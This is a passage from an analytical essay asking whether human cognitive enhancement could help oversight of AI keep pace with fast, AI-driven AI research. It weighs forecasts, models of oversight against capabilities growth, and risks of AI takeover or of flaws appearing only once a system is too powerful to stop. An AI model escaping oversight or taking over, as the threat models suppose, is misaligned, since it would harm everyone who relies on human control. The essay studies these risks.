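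Programmes also need time to spread. Iodised salt reached most American kitchens within a few years, and blood lead fell sharply within five years of the end of leaded petrol, but Norway took 17 years to lengthen compulsory schooling nationwide.

The table shows estimates of how much of each programme's eventual effect on the workforce would have arrived by a given year. The estimates cover people aged 25 to 64, and assume that there are equal numbers of people at every age and that the programme starts today.

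| Intervention | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulant (while people keep taking it) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-year training for working adults | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra year of school at 15 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Iodine in pregnancy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Lead removal, completed over five years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 31% |
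| Embryo selection, spreading over 20 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Strong amplification, after ten years of development | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

In the iodine row, the oldest beneficiaries are 39 after 40 years, so 14 of the 40 age groups in the workforce have the gain. All 40 would have it after another 26 years. The ten years for developing strong amplification are a guess. Other guesses would change the last row by a few percentage points, but none would add anything to its first three columns. Even after 40 years, hardly any of the people enhanced before birth would be old enough to run an agency.

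### How soon AI systems may do AI research

The most important recent evidence on the speed of AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warns that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

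Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling a company's progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' speed. AI systems improve through better software and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software improvements depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives both equal weight, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers would have to work ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

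Someone has to check the results of that extra work, and a reviewer who gains a few IQ points does not become ten times faster.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in response to METR's report. They now think that, unless someone deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Cotra's post and the November forecast both rely heavily on the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

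Earlier forecasts gave AI a little longer. The table compares them with the age of the child conceived in December 2026.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast | Child's age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researcher that replaces all human ones | Probably 2027 | Newborn at most |
| Redwood Research, spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | 1 |
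| METR, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 | 4 or 5 |

The second row comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which doubled its earlier estimate after AI systems completed software projects that would take people months. The third comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). That note also criticises the model that Lifland and colleagues were using at the time, because changing a single uncertain parameter could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. A range that wide is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but even in 2049 the child would be only 21 or 22.

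Kapoor and colleagues are more sceptical about automated research. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If Kapoor and colleagues are also right that organisations change more slowly than AI does, overseers would have more time. But they expect AI to keep improving quickly, and their argument doesn't show that overseers would have 25 years.

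Recent experience counts against assuming that the slower forecasters are right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world politics, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test for forecasts about decades, but the results don't support a plan that depends on AI arriving late.

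### Halting AI development first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that enhanced people would lose a race against AI. Its leaders answer "No" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They compare the idea to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Someone might eventually build a horse as fast as a racing car, but other people would have built the car first. They therefore want to stop AI development first and use the time to make some researchers much more capable.

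Those researchers would work on alignment, the problem of building an AI system whose goals match what people want. If Anyone Builds It presents alignment as solvable in principle but beyond today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only sounds right. Alchemists had the same trouble. They believed they were learning to make gold, and it took centuries of failed experiments to show that they weren't. Most sciences can recover from such mistakes, but according to MIRI, a mistake about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, would kill everyone.

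Many AI researchers hope to have AI systems, rather than enhanced people, solve alignment. MIRI objects that a system clever enough to succeed where the best people fail would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposal. Enhanced people would be safer because they would have the same kind of brain and the same basic emotions as the rest of us.

MIRI's case that cognitively enhanced people would also succeed depends on the example of Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data, long before satellites could confirm it. MIRI argues that people a step or two beyond him might notice when they were fooling themselves, and might eventually expect an idea to work only when it does.

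This part of the argument has the least evidence. Despite his extraordinary ability, Einstein spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked, without recognizing that he should give it up. In Stanovich and West's experiments, students with high entrance scores were as likely as others to overrate arguments they agreed with. MIRI could correctly reply that neither example shows how people well beyond Einstein would reason, but that also means nobody can test the claim until such people exist.

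The claim that nobody could check an AI system's proposal is also uncertain. The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* recognised correct answers that contradicted their own, but their problems had definite answers they could recalculate. If alignment proposals are like that, today's researchers may be able to check them with AI help. But MIRI's objection is much stronger if a flaw would show up only after a system had become too powerful to stop.

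MIRI writes on its website that human enhancement is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". It thinks enhancement might work only if many enhanced researchers had years or decades to spend on the problem, and it is very uncertain even then. It recommends that the world also invest in other approaches during a halt. MIRI acknowledges that a small team of geniuses in charge of superintelligence might seize power. As safeguards, it proposes choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and having them work in a well-designed institution.

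The halt would have to last roughly 45 to 55 years if developing the methods took ten years, the children needed 25 years to grow up, and the research took another 10 to 20 years. A halt that began in 2027 would end between 2072 and 2082. Every government with advanced computer chips would have to keep its promise through about a dozen American presidential terms, while the computing power needed to break it probably fell.

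Such a halt would greatly help oversight even if nobody became more intelligent. If the amount of AI work to check stopped growing, it would no longer outpace small gains in reviewers' speed. That amount could still rise for some years, though, because a halt on building more powerful systems would not stop companies from using current ones more widely. Today's researchers would also have decades to study existing systems, and the gains from providing iodine and removing lead would have time to arrive. In MIRI's proposal, most of the benefit to oversight would therefore come from the halt itself, unless alignment is too hard for unenhanced people.

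### Choosing among embryos

The only genetic method that parents can already buy is embryo selection. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in the laboratory. A company then reads each embryo's DNA and adds up thousands of variants, each of which slightly raises or lowers expected intelligence. The parents can choose the embryo with the highest total. The expected gain over choosing at random is roughly:

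gain in IQ points = k × 15 × √(share of variance predicted ÷ 2)

Here k is how many standard deviations the best of a group is above the group's average. It is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The share of variance predicted is how much of the variation in IQ between people the DNA score accounts for. The formula halves this share because embryos with the same parents have about half as much genetic variance as unrelated people.

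| Share of variance predicted | Best of 2 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 2.1 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 18% | 2.5 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| 33% | 3.4 | 9.4 | 11.4 |

The published estimates fit this pattern. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates the accuracy of available scores at a little over 12%. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of about 6 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos, which fits the 2019 conclusion of Karavani and colleagues that such screening is of limited use. It also reports that one person's scores on tests 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average. According to a reader's comment in the magazine Aporia, the calculator of Herasight, a company that screens embryos, gives about 7 points, which is only about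 a point more than the simulation and would imply an accuracy of about 18%.

Better predictors would help, up to a limit. The last row of the table uses the estimate in Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that common variants account for at least 33% of the differences in current test scores. Gwern treats the resulting gain of about 9 points as an upper bound for this kind of selection. Going from ten embryos to twenty adds much less than the first ten did, and many women who use IVF don't get ten.

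Practical problems lower these figures further. The chosen embryo may not lead to a birth, and if each attempt had a 50% chance and the parents tried the embryos in order of score, the gain would shrink from 5.7 points to about 4. A DNA score can also seem more accurate than it is, because parents who pass on helpful variants often provide a helpful home as well. All the embryos would grow up in the same home, so that part of the score's accuracy doesn't help parents choose between them.

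Embryo selection, which Shulman and Bostrom (2014) examined in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, would raise a country's average IQ very little, because few parents would use it. If 3% of babies came from selected embryos and gained 6 IQ points each, the average for their generation would rise by 0.18 points. Even if uptake were 3% from the start, the average for the whole workforce would be only about 0.06 points higher after 40 years.

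The effect on the upper tail could be larger. If the 3% were a random sample of the population, the number of people above 145 in their generation would rise by about 7%. But IVF and genetic tests are expensive, so the buyers would probably be richer and better educated than average. If their children would have averaged 110 without selection, the number above 145 would rise by about 37%, but the gap between rich and poor would widen.

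A commenter on *New cause area* claims that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, can raise IQ for less than $1 per point. Even if the true cost were a hundred times as high, it would be cheaper than IVF. The post's author agrees that removing lead is a fantastic intervention but replies that "You can't double-remove lead", meaning that once it is gone, further gains have to come from somewhere else.

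### Repeated selection and gene editing

A gain of 6 points is far below what MIRI proposes. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes as tsvibt, sets a more specific goal in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He wants many people 7 standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of 205 if the scale were meaningful that far from the average. A bell curve would put about one person in a trillion at that level, so the world's roughly eight billion people would probably include none.

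Benson-Tilsen thinks a laboratory could get much closer to a genome whose DNA score for IQ is 10 standard deviations above average by selecting embryos repeatedly. It would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos, and select again, repeating this for several generations without waiting for each one to grow up. Another route to the same score is to edit many variants in one cell. A score that predicts 12% of the variance in IQ has a correlation of √0.12, or 0.35, with IQ, so the expected gain is about 3.5 standard deviations, which Benson-Tilsen rounds to 50 IQ points.

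The arithmetic is correct, but it extends a pattern found in ordinary people to genomes unlike any that have existed. Variants that each help a little may not keep adding up when thousands are combined in one genome. A gain of 50 points would also fall short of the goal. If a million such children averaged 150, with the usual spread, only about 120 would exceed 205.

The biology is also unfinished. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes an embryo switches on. Cells grown in a dish can have the wrong marks, and an embryo made from them may develop badly. Benson-Tilsen calls restoring the right marks the main bottleneck and says scientists do not fully understand how to do it.

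Scientists can edit a human embryo, but safely making enough edits for a large gain in IQ would be much harder. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, partly because editing can cut DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. He Jiankui had targeted a single gene, whereas a gain of 50 IQ points would take 250 successful edits in one embryo if a typical variant added 0.2 points (an assumed figure).

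Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2015, the US Congress barred the drug regulator from considering trials of this, and it has repeatedly renewed the ban. If regulators allowed the procedure but required a small first group of children to be observed until they were 18, the gains would arrive even later. With ten years of development, 18 years of observation and 25 years for the next group to grow up, large numbers of enhanced adults would first appear around 2080.

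There are also ethical objections that better technology would not remove. The child can't consent, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. A critic in the discussion of *New cause area* fears what would happen if one country adopted the technology and its neighbour banned it, because people who have thought others genetically inferior have treated them terribly. Another commenter says that talk of eugenics, the project of breeding better people, drives away the groups it has harmed. The post's author answers that parents should decide freely and that the technology should be cheap enough for everyone. The first critic's best point is that the technology's inventors would not decide how governments used it.

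Selecting for intelligence might also bring unwanted traits. The author reports a slight positive correlation (about 0.2) between intelligence and autism, but says that most other psychiatric conditions become less common as IQ rises.

Attitudes may change. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which only 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. It adds that attitudes to IVF were similarly negative until Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy in 1978. But IVF helped people who could not otherwise have a child, and choosing between healthy embryos meets a less urgent need.

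### Enhancing adults instead

A method that made adults much more intelligent would avoid the 25-year wait, but most of an adult's brain development is already over. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, notes that genes cause many of the differences in ability by acting early in development. Editing adults' brain cells would therefore come too late for many variants, and it would reach only some of the cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit for this method is 2 to 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, and he considers delivery to the brain a serious problem.

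Brain implants are no closer. *Overview* estimates that current ones provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and that a large effect on problem-solving would probably take over a million. Electrodes also kill more nerve cells than they record. MIRI adds that people can already get information into their brains quickly by looking at a screen.

Research on enhancing adults would itself be slow. In *FAQ*, a 2026 article on whether genetic methods would come too late, Benson-Tilsen points out that billions of living people provide data on which genes go with intelligence, whereas someone who tries a new brain treatment on a volunteer might wait a year for a single result, partly spoiled by the volunteer's practice on the tests. He expects adult methods to take decades unless a government funds an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

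### Betting on slow AI

Shulman raised the main objection in a 2023 comment. He argues that genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect, so it matters only to people who bet on slow AI progress. Other kinds of enhancement would not let people keep up with advanced AI for more than a few weeks or months. If they help at all, it must be by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first very capable systems. This argument favours small gains for adults now over large gains for children later.

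In *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic methods are almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that can think through new problems well enough to improve itself and take over the world. But he doubts that anyone should be very confident it will arrive that soon. In his view, current AI systems got most of their skills by imitating human work, and still learn less from each example and form fewer original concepts than people do. He also argues that faster coding won't speed up the research that matters most. In *Views on when AGI comes*, he admits he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take.

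METR's finding weakens the argument about coding, since Anthropic's overall progress seems to have doubled and coding is only part of the work. Benson-Tilsen could answer that the company is progressing faster with an approach that doesn't lead to AGI. That is possible, but it becomes harder to believe as AI systems take over more of the research.

His better argument does not depend on long odds being likely. Suppose enhanced people would end the danger from AGI in 50 years, and more funding now would bring that forward to 40. The extra funding then prevents a catastrophe if AGI would otherwise have arrived between those dates. With the same chance of arrival every year, the benefit is easy to calculate:

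| Chance that AGI arrives in a given year | Not here after 40 years | Not here after 50 years | Benefit (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 |

The first two rows are Benson-Tilsen's examples. In the second, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within seven years, and he reasonably considers a 1-point reduction in extinction risk very valuable. The third row shows how quickly the benefit disappears for someone who expects AGI even sooner.

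The argument partly holds up because most people's uncertainty does not match any single row. Someone might be 80% sure that AGI will arrive within ten years, but think that if this view is wrong, the 5% row is about right. For that person, the benefit is a fifth of 5.2, or about 1 point. The benefit therefore depends on how likely one thinks it is that the whole case for fast AI is mistaken.

The calculation is also generous in assuming that AGI without enhanced people means catastrophe, that enhanced people would certainly prevent it, and that funding could save ten full years. If enhanced people had a one-in-five chance of preventing catastrophe, the 1-point benefit would fall to 0.2 points. That could still justify some money for a neglected field as a hedge, but not taking people away from work that could help before 2032.

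Benson-Tilsen also argues that a pause in AI development can't last forever, so some people should spend it working on a lasting solution, starting with the slowest work. If enhancement is the only lasting solution, then bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. This is a good reason to start work on enhancement early, but it applies equally to other slow projects, including alignment research by people of ordinary ability.

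### Whether enhancement could make a halt more likely

A small increase in the chance of a halt could gain more time than faster reviewing. Suppose modest enhancement made a 20-year halt 1 percentage point more likely. The expected delay would be 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. By comparison, a 3% gain in reviewing speed would offset 16 days of growth in AI work if that work doubles every year. However, the 1-point figure is invented, and there is little evidence for any such effect.

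The best evidence is still the experiment in which more intelligent students kept to profitable agreements more often. Their advantage largely disappeared when a game was likely to end soon. A government is in much the same position if it believes the next AI system will determine who dominates the world.

A child born in September 2027 can't vote until 2045, so better nutrition can't influence an agreement that governments would need by 2032. Only adults could change their minds in time. Nobody has shown that a stimulant makes a negotiator more likely to accept a treaty, and Americans have already told pollsters that they want AI to slow down. Explaining the risks to voters and officials might do more than improving their reasoning.

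Benson-Tilsen suggests a less direct effect in *FAQ*. Companies justify AGI by promising new medicines and general abundance. If enhanced people could credibly provide those benefits, the companies would have a weaker excuse for taking the risk. He doubts that the effect would be large, because many developers want money, power or status and would find another justification. Investors who expect returns within a few years are also unlikely to wait for enhanced children to grow up.

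Proposals for strong amplification could even make a halt harder to achieve. A coalition against dangerous AI would probably need religious conservatives and disability campaigners as well as scientists, and many of them object to choosing embryos for intelligence. *If Anyone Builds It* asks people who dislike the idea to support a shutdown anyway and argue about enhancement afterwards. That is sensible advice, but it means advocates have to win support for a halt without help from enhancement.

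## Whether the gains would speed up AI as much as its oversight

A cognitive enhancement programme, such as giving iodine to babies, cannot target only future AI auditors, so it also makes the people who will build AI systems more able. A general gain in ability therefore helps only if it speeds up oversight more than capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful, and it does harm if capabilities research speeds up more.

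### Why speed alone changes little

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. People would do the same things in the same order, only sooner. Cognitive enhancement can therefore change outcomes only by speeding up some activities more than others.

A simple model makes this precise. Capabilities advance by c points a year, oversight advances by s points a year, and a dangerous system arrives when capabilities reach 100 points. That takes 100 ÷ c years, so:

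oversight points when the dangerous system arrives = 100 × s ÷ c

Suppose AI capability grows by c = 10 points a year and oversight by s = 8, both invented rates. A system that requires 100 points of capability then arrives after ten years, when oversight has reached 80 points. If enhancement makes both grow 3% faster, the system arrives about 15 weeks earlier, and oversight is still at 80 points when it does.

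Some dangers do depend on speed. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which grow with the time spent in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which come from a single transition. A soldier with his head above a parapet faces a state risk, because he is more likely to be shot the longer he stays there. Asteroids and nuclear war between rival countries are state risks for humanity. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

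Faster progress shortens humanity's exposure to state risks if it leads to a safer world. A step risk depends on how well prepared people are when they take the step. Bostrom thinks the state risks of waiting another decade are low, so a delay would be worthwhile if it improved preparation.

Depending on the problem, more time or more intelligence may do more to improve preparation. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give each war after its invention a one-in-ten chance of destroying civilisation. Countries might need generations of experience to learn to live in peace, and greater intelligence might not speed this up much. In that case, enhancement would bring the weapon sooner and leave countries less time to prepare.

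Bostrom considers the control of superintelligence a different kind of problem, because it calls for foresight and theory, and nobody can practise on a superintelligence beforehand. He thinks enhancement would help research on control (s) more than AI development (c). AI developers can make up for a lack of insight by running more experiments, which is harder to do in research on control. People also need foresight to see that control deserves effort. Enhancement would also put more able people in charge when the system arrived, a benefit the model leaves out. He tentatively concludes that enhancement is desirable.

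The first reason looks weaker than it did in 2014. Much oversight research is now experimental. For example, Engels and colleagues ran contests in which weaker AI models oversaw stronger ones. Researchers can practise on systems that are not yet dangerous, so experiments can partly replace insight in oversight too. Bostrom's argument still applies to faults that would appear only in a system too powerful to stop.

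### Whether faster growth is dangerous

Muehlhauser had reached the opposite conclusion in 2013. He expected any powerful enhancement method to spread widely and speed up growth, and he leaned towards thinking that a slower-growing world had a better chance of making AI safe.

He also doubted that intelligence was the scarcest input. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out how to build safe AI in 50 to 150 years, if they worked on the right problems and were not in a race. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either keeps improving above an IQ of about 140. The finding that high entrance scores did not protect students from common reasoning errors gives his view some support. In the model's terms, he feared that enhancement would raise c and hardly change s.

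Giving the enhancement only to AI safety researchers would avoid this problem, but Muehlhauser thought it would be very hard to keep the method secret. He imagined one exception, a technique with roughly a 10% chance of causing cancer, which perhaps only people devoted to safe AI would use.

His assumption about growth is open to dispute. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. If a dangerous technology already exists, halting growth is not safe, while further growth can bring technical solutions and make societies willing to pay more for safety.

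However, according to a passage from their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises the risk of a transition if it means running more dangerous experiments at once and the danger grows more than in proportion to their number. Running the same experiments earlier leaves the total risk unchanged.

For example, a technology might require ten dangerous experiments. At one a year, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 9.6%. At two a year, with a 2% chance each year, the work takes five years and the total risk is still 9.6%. But if hurried staff make more mistakes and the yearly risk is 3%, the total rises to about 14%.

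Chan and colleagues warn that faster progress leaves less time for each decision, so AI companies may well be in the last situation. But a 3% speed-up would hurry their staff very little. Muehlhauser's worry about growth therefore applies better to strong amplification than to iodine or lead removal, though his doubt about philosophical skill applies to all three.

### Why oversight might gain more

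Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides in a pair of essays about human intelligence amplification (HIA). He favours it, and has gains of 30 to 50 IQ points in mind. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he uses the reversal test, which he credits to Bostrom. If neither lowering nor raising human intelligence would reduce the danger from AI, the present level would have to be the best possible, which would be a strange coincidence. So if lowering it would not help, raising it probably would.

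Benson-Tilsen admits that this isn't a proof. Someone who agrees with Muehlhauser could say that a less intelligent world would be safer because it would take longer to build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen's second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, suggests another answer, that the present level of intelligence may be special because laws and customs have adapted to it. Regulators might therefore lose control of people much cleverer than those they are used to. This objection is stronger against a gain of 50 IQ points than against one of 3, because the Flynn effect used to add 3 points every ten years, which gave institutions time to adjust.

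Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and how to care for the patient afterwards. Similarly, it is easier to build an AI system that does great harm than one that reliably does good. People who only want a powerful system can learn from failed attempts, but those who want a safe one may not survive their first serious failure. They need to get more right in advance, which takes more ideas.

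This argument shows that safety research needs ideas, but not that extra cognitive ability would produce them efficiently. The second essay gives reasons to think it would not. Capabilities researchers can test an idea quickly, combine it with others and divide the work among many people, and a new training method may improve many different systems. Safety researchers often learn only that an approach can't work, and a newcomer has to understand many such failures before looking in the right place. Safety research also demands patience and humility, which may not rise with IQ.

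According to the same essay, safety research benefits most from more people of extreme ability, whereas capabilities research can also make good use of moderately able people. Even a modest programme could help supply people of extreme ability. If everyone gained 3 points, the number of people above 145 would grow by 89%, compared with 58% for the number above 130. A programme that mostly helped low scorers would do little for either kind of research.

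Finally, Benson-Tilsen expects abler researchers to recognise danger sooner. Someone who understands exponential growth well might be alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic, while others still see a small number. AI developers would also find it harder to dismiss their critics as ignorant if many people clearly abler than today's developers called the work too dangerous.

A commenter on the second essay replies that an estimated 1 million to 11 million people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the dangers of AI, although the subject is now well known. Even at the lowest estimate, the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 count of AI safety workers would equal about one in 900 of this group. This is a fair challenge, but most very able people don't build AI either. A better test would check whether the most able AI developers are more likely than their colleagues to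 move to safety work, but nobody seems to have done it.

### Why AI companies might gain more

The second essay divides capabilities research into two kinds. "Red" research scales up methods that already work, using huge computers and a lot of money. "Blue" research looks for new ideas. Enhancement would speed up blue research most, because it depends most on ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate, since a few people with ordinary computers can do it, whereas officials can find a large data centre by its electricity use.

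Red research would gain less directly, but its money and status attract talent. The essay points out that people have kept joining it despite prominent warnings. Enhanced children would grow up hearing about both the danger and the salaries, and many might still choose to work in it.

Regulation would probably gain least. It requires campaigners to explain the danger, officials to negotiate, and voters to change their minds, all of which take time. Most of these people would be adults who never received the enhancement. Benson-Tilsen compares the possible result to tax evaders improving faster than the tax office, which may at some point lose control of them.

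Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe every argument on his list, though he writes that some of them give him pause. The argument about money has the most support. OpenAI alone reportedly planned to hire more people in a year than the 2025 count recorded in all of AI safety.

But enhancement is not necessarily harmful even if most new talent goes to AI companies. Suppose 97 of every 100 able people in the field already work on capabilities and 3 on safety. If newcomers divide in the same way, both groups grow by the same percentage, and the ratio of s to c stays the same as long as both kinds of research make equally good use of the extra people. Enhancement does harm only if capabilities research makes better use of them, or if newcomers are more drawn to capabilities than their predecessors were.

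Benson-Tilsen responds to the worry about talent by arguing that a society that sends its smartest people into dangerous work has a fault it should fix, and that fixing it will take brainpower. This is reasonable in the long run, but the fix would have to come before most of the new talent arrived, so people of today's ability would have to start it.

The essay mentions further risks of strong amplification. A country that defied an international ban on it might also defy limits on AI, and a bitter political fight over enhanced children could distract governments from AI. Less controversial measures, such as removing lead from spices, are unlikely to provoke such a fight.

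### Intelligence without better morals

Persson and Savulescu (2008), as summarized by Harris (2010) in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argue that causing great harm is easier than doing equal good, that science is giving smaller and smaller groups the power to kill millions, and that a large population will always contain someone willing to use that power. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, so it would increase this danger until people also became morally better.

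Harris rejects the claim that harming is easier than helping. He points to a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up an aeroplane carrying 290 people, probably saving everyone within moments. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that such opportunities are very rare. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many.

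Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument here, because if everyone gained 3 IQ points, the number of would-be mass murderers with an IQ above 145 would grow by about the same proportion as the number of equally able auditors. But malice is only one possible cause of an AI catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence and negligence are dangerous too, and cognitive enhancement might at least reduce incompetence.

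Harris adds that better thinking can improve morals, because prejudice often rests on false beliefs. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that the two kinds of enhancement are hard to separate. The Oxford Martin School article notes that England's murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6 in recent times, while knowledge and wealth grew enormously. But many other things changed over those seven centuries, and a lower average does not rule out the harm that Persson and Savulescu fear a single person might do.

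The philosopher Elizabeth Fenton raised a more damaging objection. Persson and Savulescu want biological methods of making people more altruistic and fair, but inventing these would require the scientific progress they fear. According to *The current debate*, a later paper, they did not answer this in their direct reply to her, *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011). In their answer to Harris, however, they largely accept the point, writing that they do not want to put cognitive enhancement on hold, because it may be necessary for finding methods of moral enhancement in time. On that reading, their argument is mainly about what the additional science should be used for.

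Gordon and Ragonese propose in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that researchers who work on moral enhancement receive cognitive enhancement first. Once safe moral enhancement existed, other people could have cognitive enhancement only if they also accepted moral enhancement. A similar plan for AI would start with the people who oversee it. A testing agency could in principle offer its staff a cognitive enhancement drug, but AI companies could buy the same drug for theirs.

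### What decides between benefit and harm

Each of these arguments amounts to a claim about how much enhancement would raise s and c. The table applies the model to several of them. The percentages are invented, and the calculation generously assumes that every worker has the gain from the first day.

| Assumption | Capabilities speed up by | Oversight speeds up by | Oversight points when the dangerous system arrives |
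| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No enhancement | 0% | 0% | 80.0 |
| Both gain equally | 3% | 3% | 80.0 |
| Oversight depends more on insight | 3% | 5% | 81.6 |
| Capabilities research makes better use of extra ability | 5% | 3% | 78.5 |
| Half of oversight progress comes from laws and experience that nobody can hurry | 3% | 1.5% | 78.8 |
| Strong amplification, and oversight gains more | 30% | 50% | 92.3 |
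| Strong amplification, and capabilities gain more | 50% | 30% | 69.3 |

Enhancement helps if it speeds up oversight by a larger percentage than it speeds up capabilities, and does harm if the reverse is true. Nobody has measured either percentage, so we don't know which would happen. For modest gains this hardly matters, because the largest change in those rows is 1.6 points, or about ten weeks of oversight work at the original rate. Strong amplification could add about a year and a half of oversight work or take away a year and four months, so its supporters need much better evidence that it would help.

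How much a small change matters also depends on how close the outcome is. A gain of 1.6 points prevents a catastrophe if safety requires 81 points, but not if it requires 90. Benson-Tilsen's second essay argues that when safety research is on track to finish too late, speeding up both safety research and AI development equally only makes the failure come sooner.

If the dangerous system in the model arrives after ten years, a child whose mother receives iodine today would be too young to help build or oversee it. So if AI will arrive too soon for childhood programmes to improve oversight, it will also arrive too soon for them to speed up its development.

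### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do a growing share of the work in both AI development and oversight, which makes human ability matter less. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which is a far larger change than any modest enhancement programme could cause. In the model, doubling c while s stays the same would cut oversight at the system's arrival from 80 points to 40. To compensate, oversight would also have to double its speed, which a few extra IQ points could not achieve. Companies' decisions about how much of their AI systems' effort goes to safety research may matter much more than which careers enhanced people choose.

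Enhancement might also become less dangerous as AI takes over capabilities research. If a round of research takes ten days and people's work takes up only one of those days, making people 3% faster speeds up the round by 0.3%. If oversight still speeds up by 1.5%, as in the row about laws and experience, it reaches 81.0 points instead of 78.8, and enhancement becomes slightly helpful instead of harmful.

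The opposite could happen if AI systems become so fast that most of the time is spent waiting for people. When people's part takes nine of the ten days, the same 3% gain speeds up the round by 2.7%. In a company where the main remaining human task is to approve what AI systems produce, more able reviewers could raise both c and s. Oversight improves if managers let reviewers use the time they save to look more closely, whereas capabilities gain if managers use it to start the next system sooner.

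## Other ways to increase oversight capacity

Calling cognitive enhancement "strategically negligible" does not deny that it does good, but compares it with other uses of the same money and time.

Supporters of lead removal claim that it can cost as little as $1 per IQ point. If it costs $100 per point instead, $10 million would raise the IQ of about 67,000 children by 1.5 points each. Roughly one person in 7 million worked full-time in AI safety in 2025, so the chance that even one of these children will do so is about 1 in 100, or 1 in 10 if the field grows tenfold. Many more of them would check AI work as part of an ordinary job, but not until about 2050. The same $10 million would employ 50 reviewers for a year, at an assumed $200,000 each, and they could start in 2027.

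### AI tools that find errors

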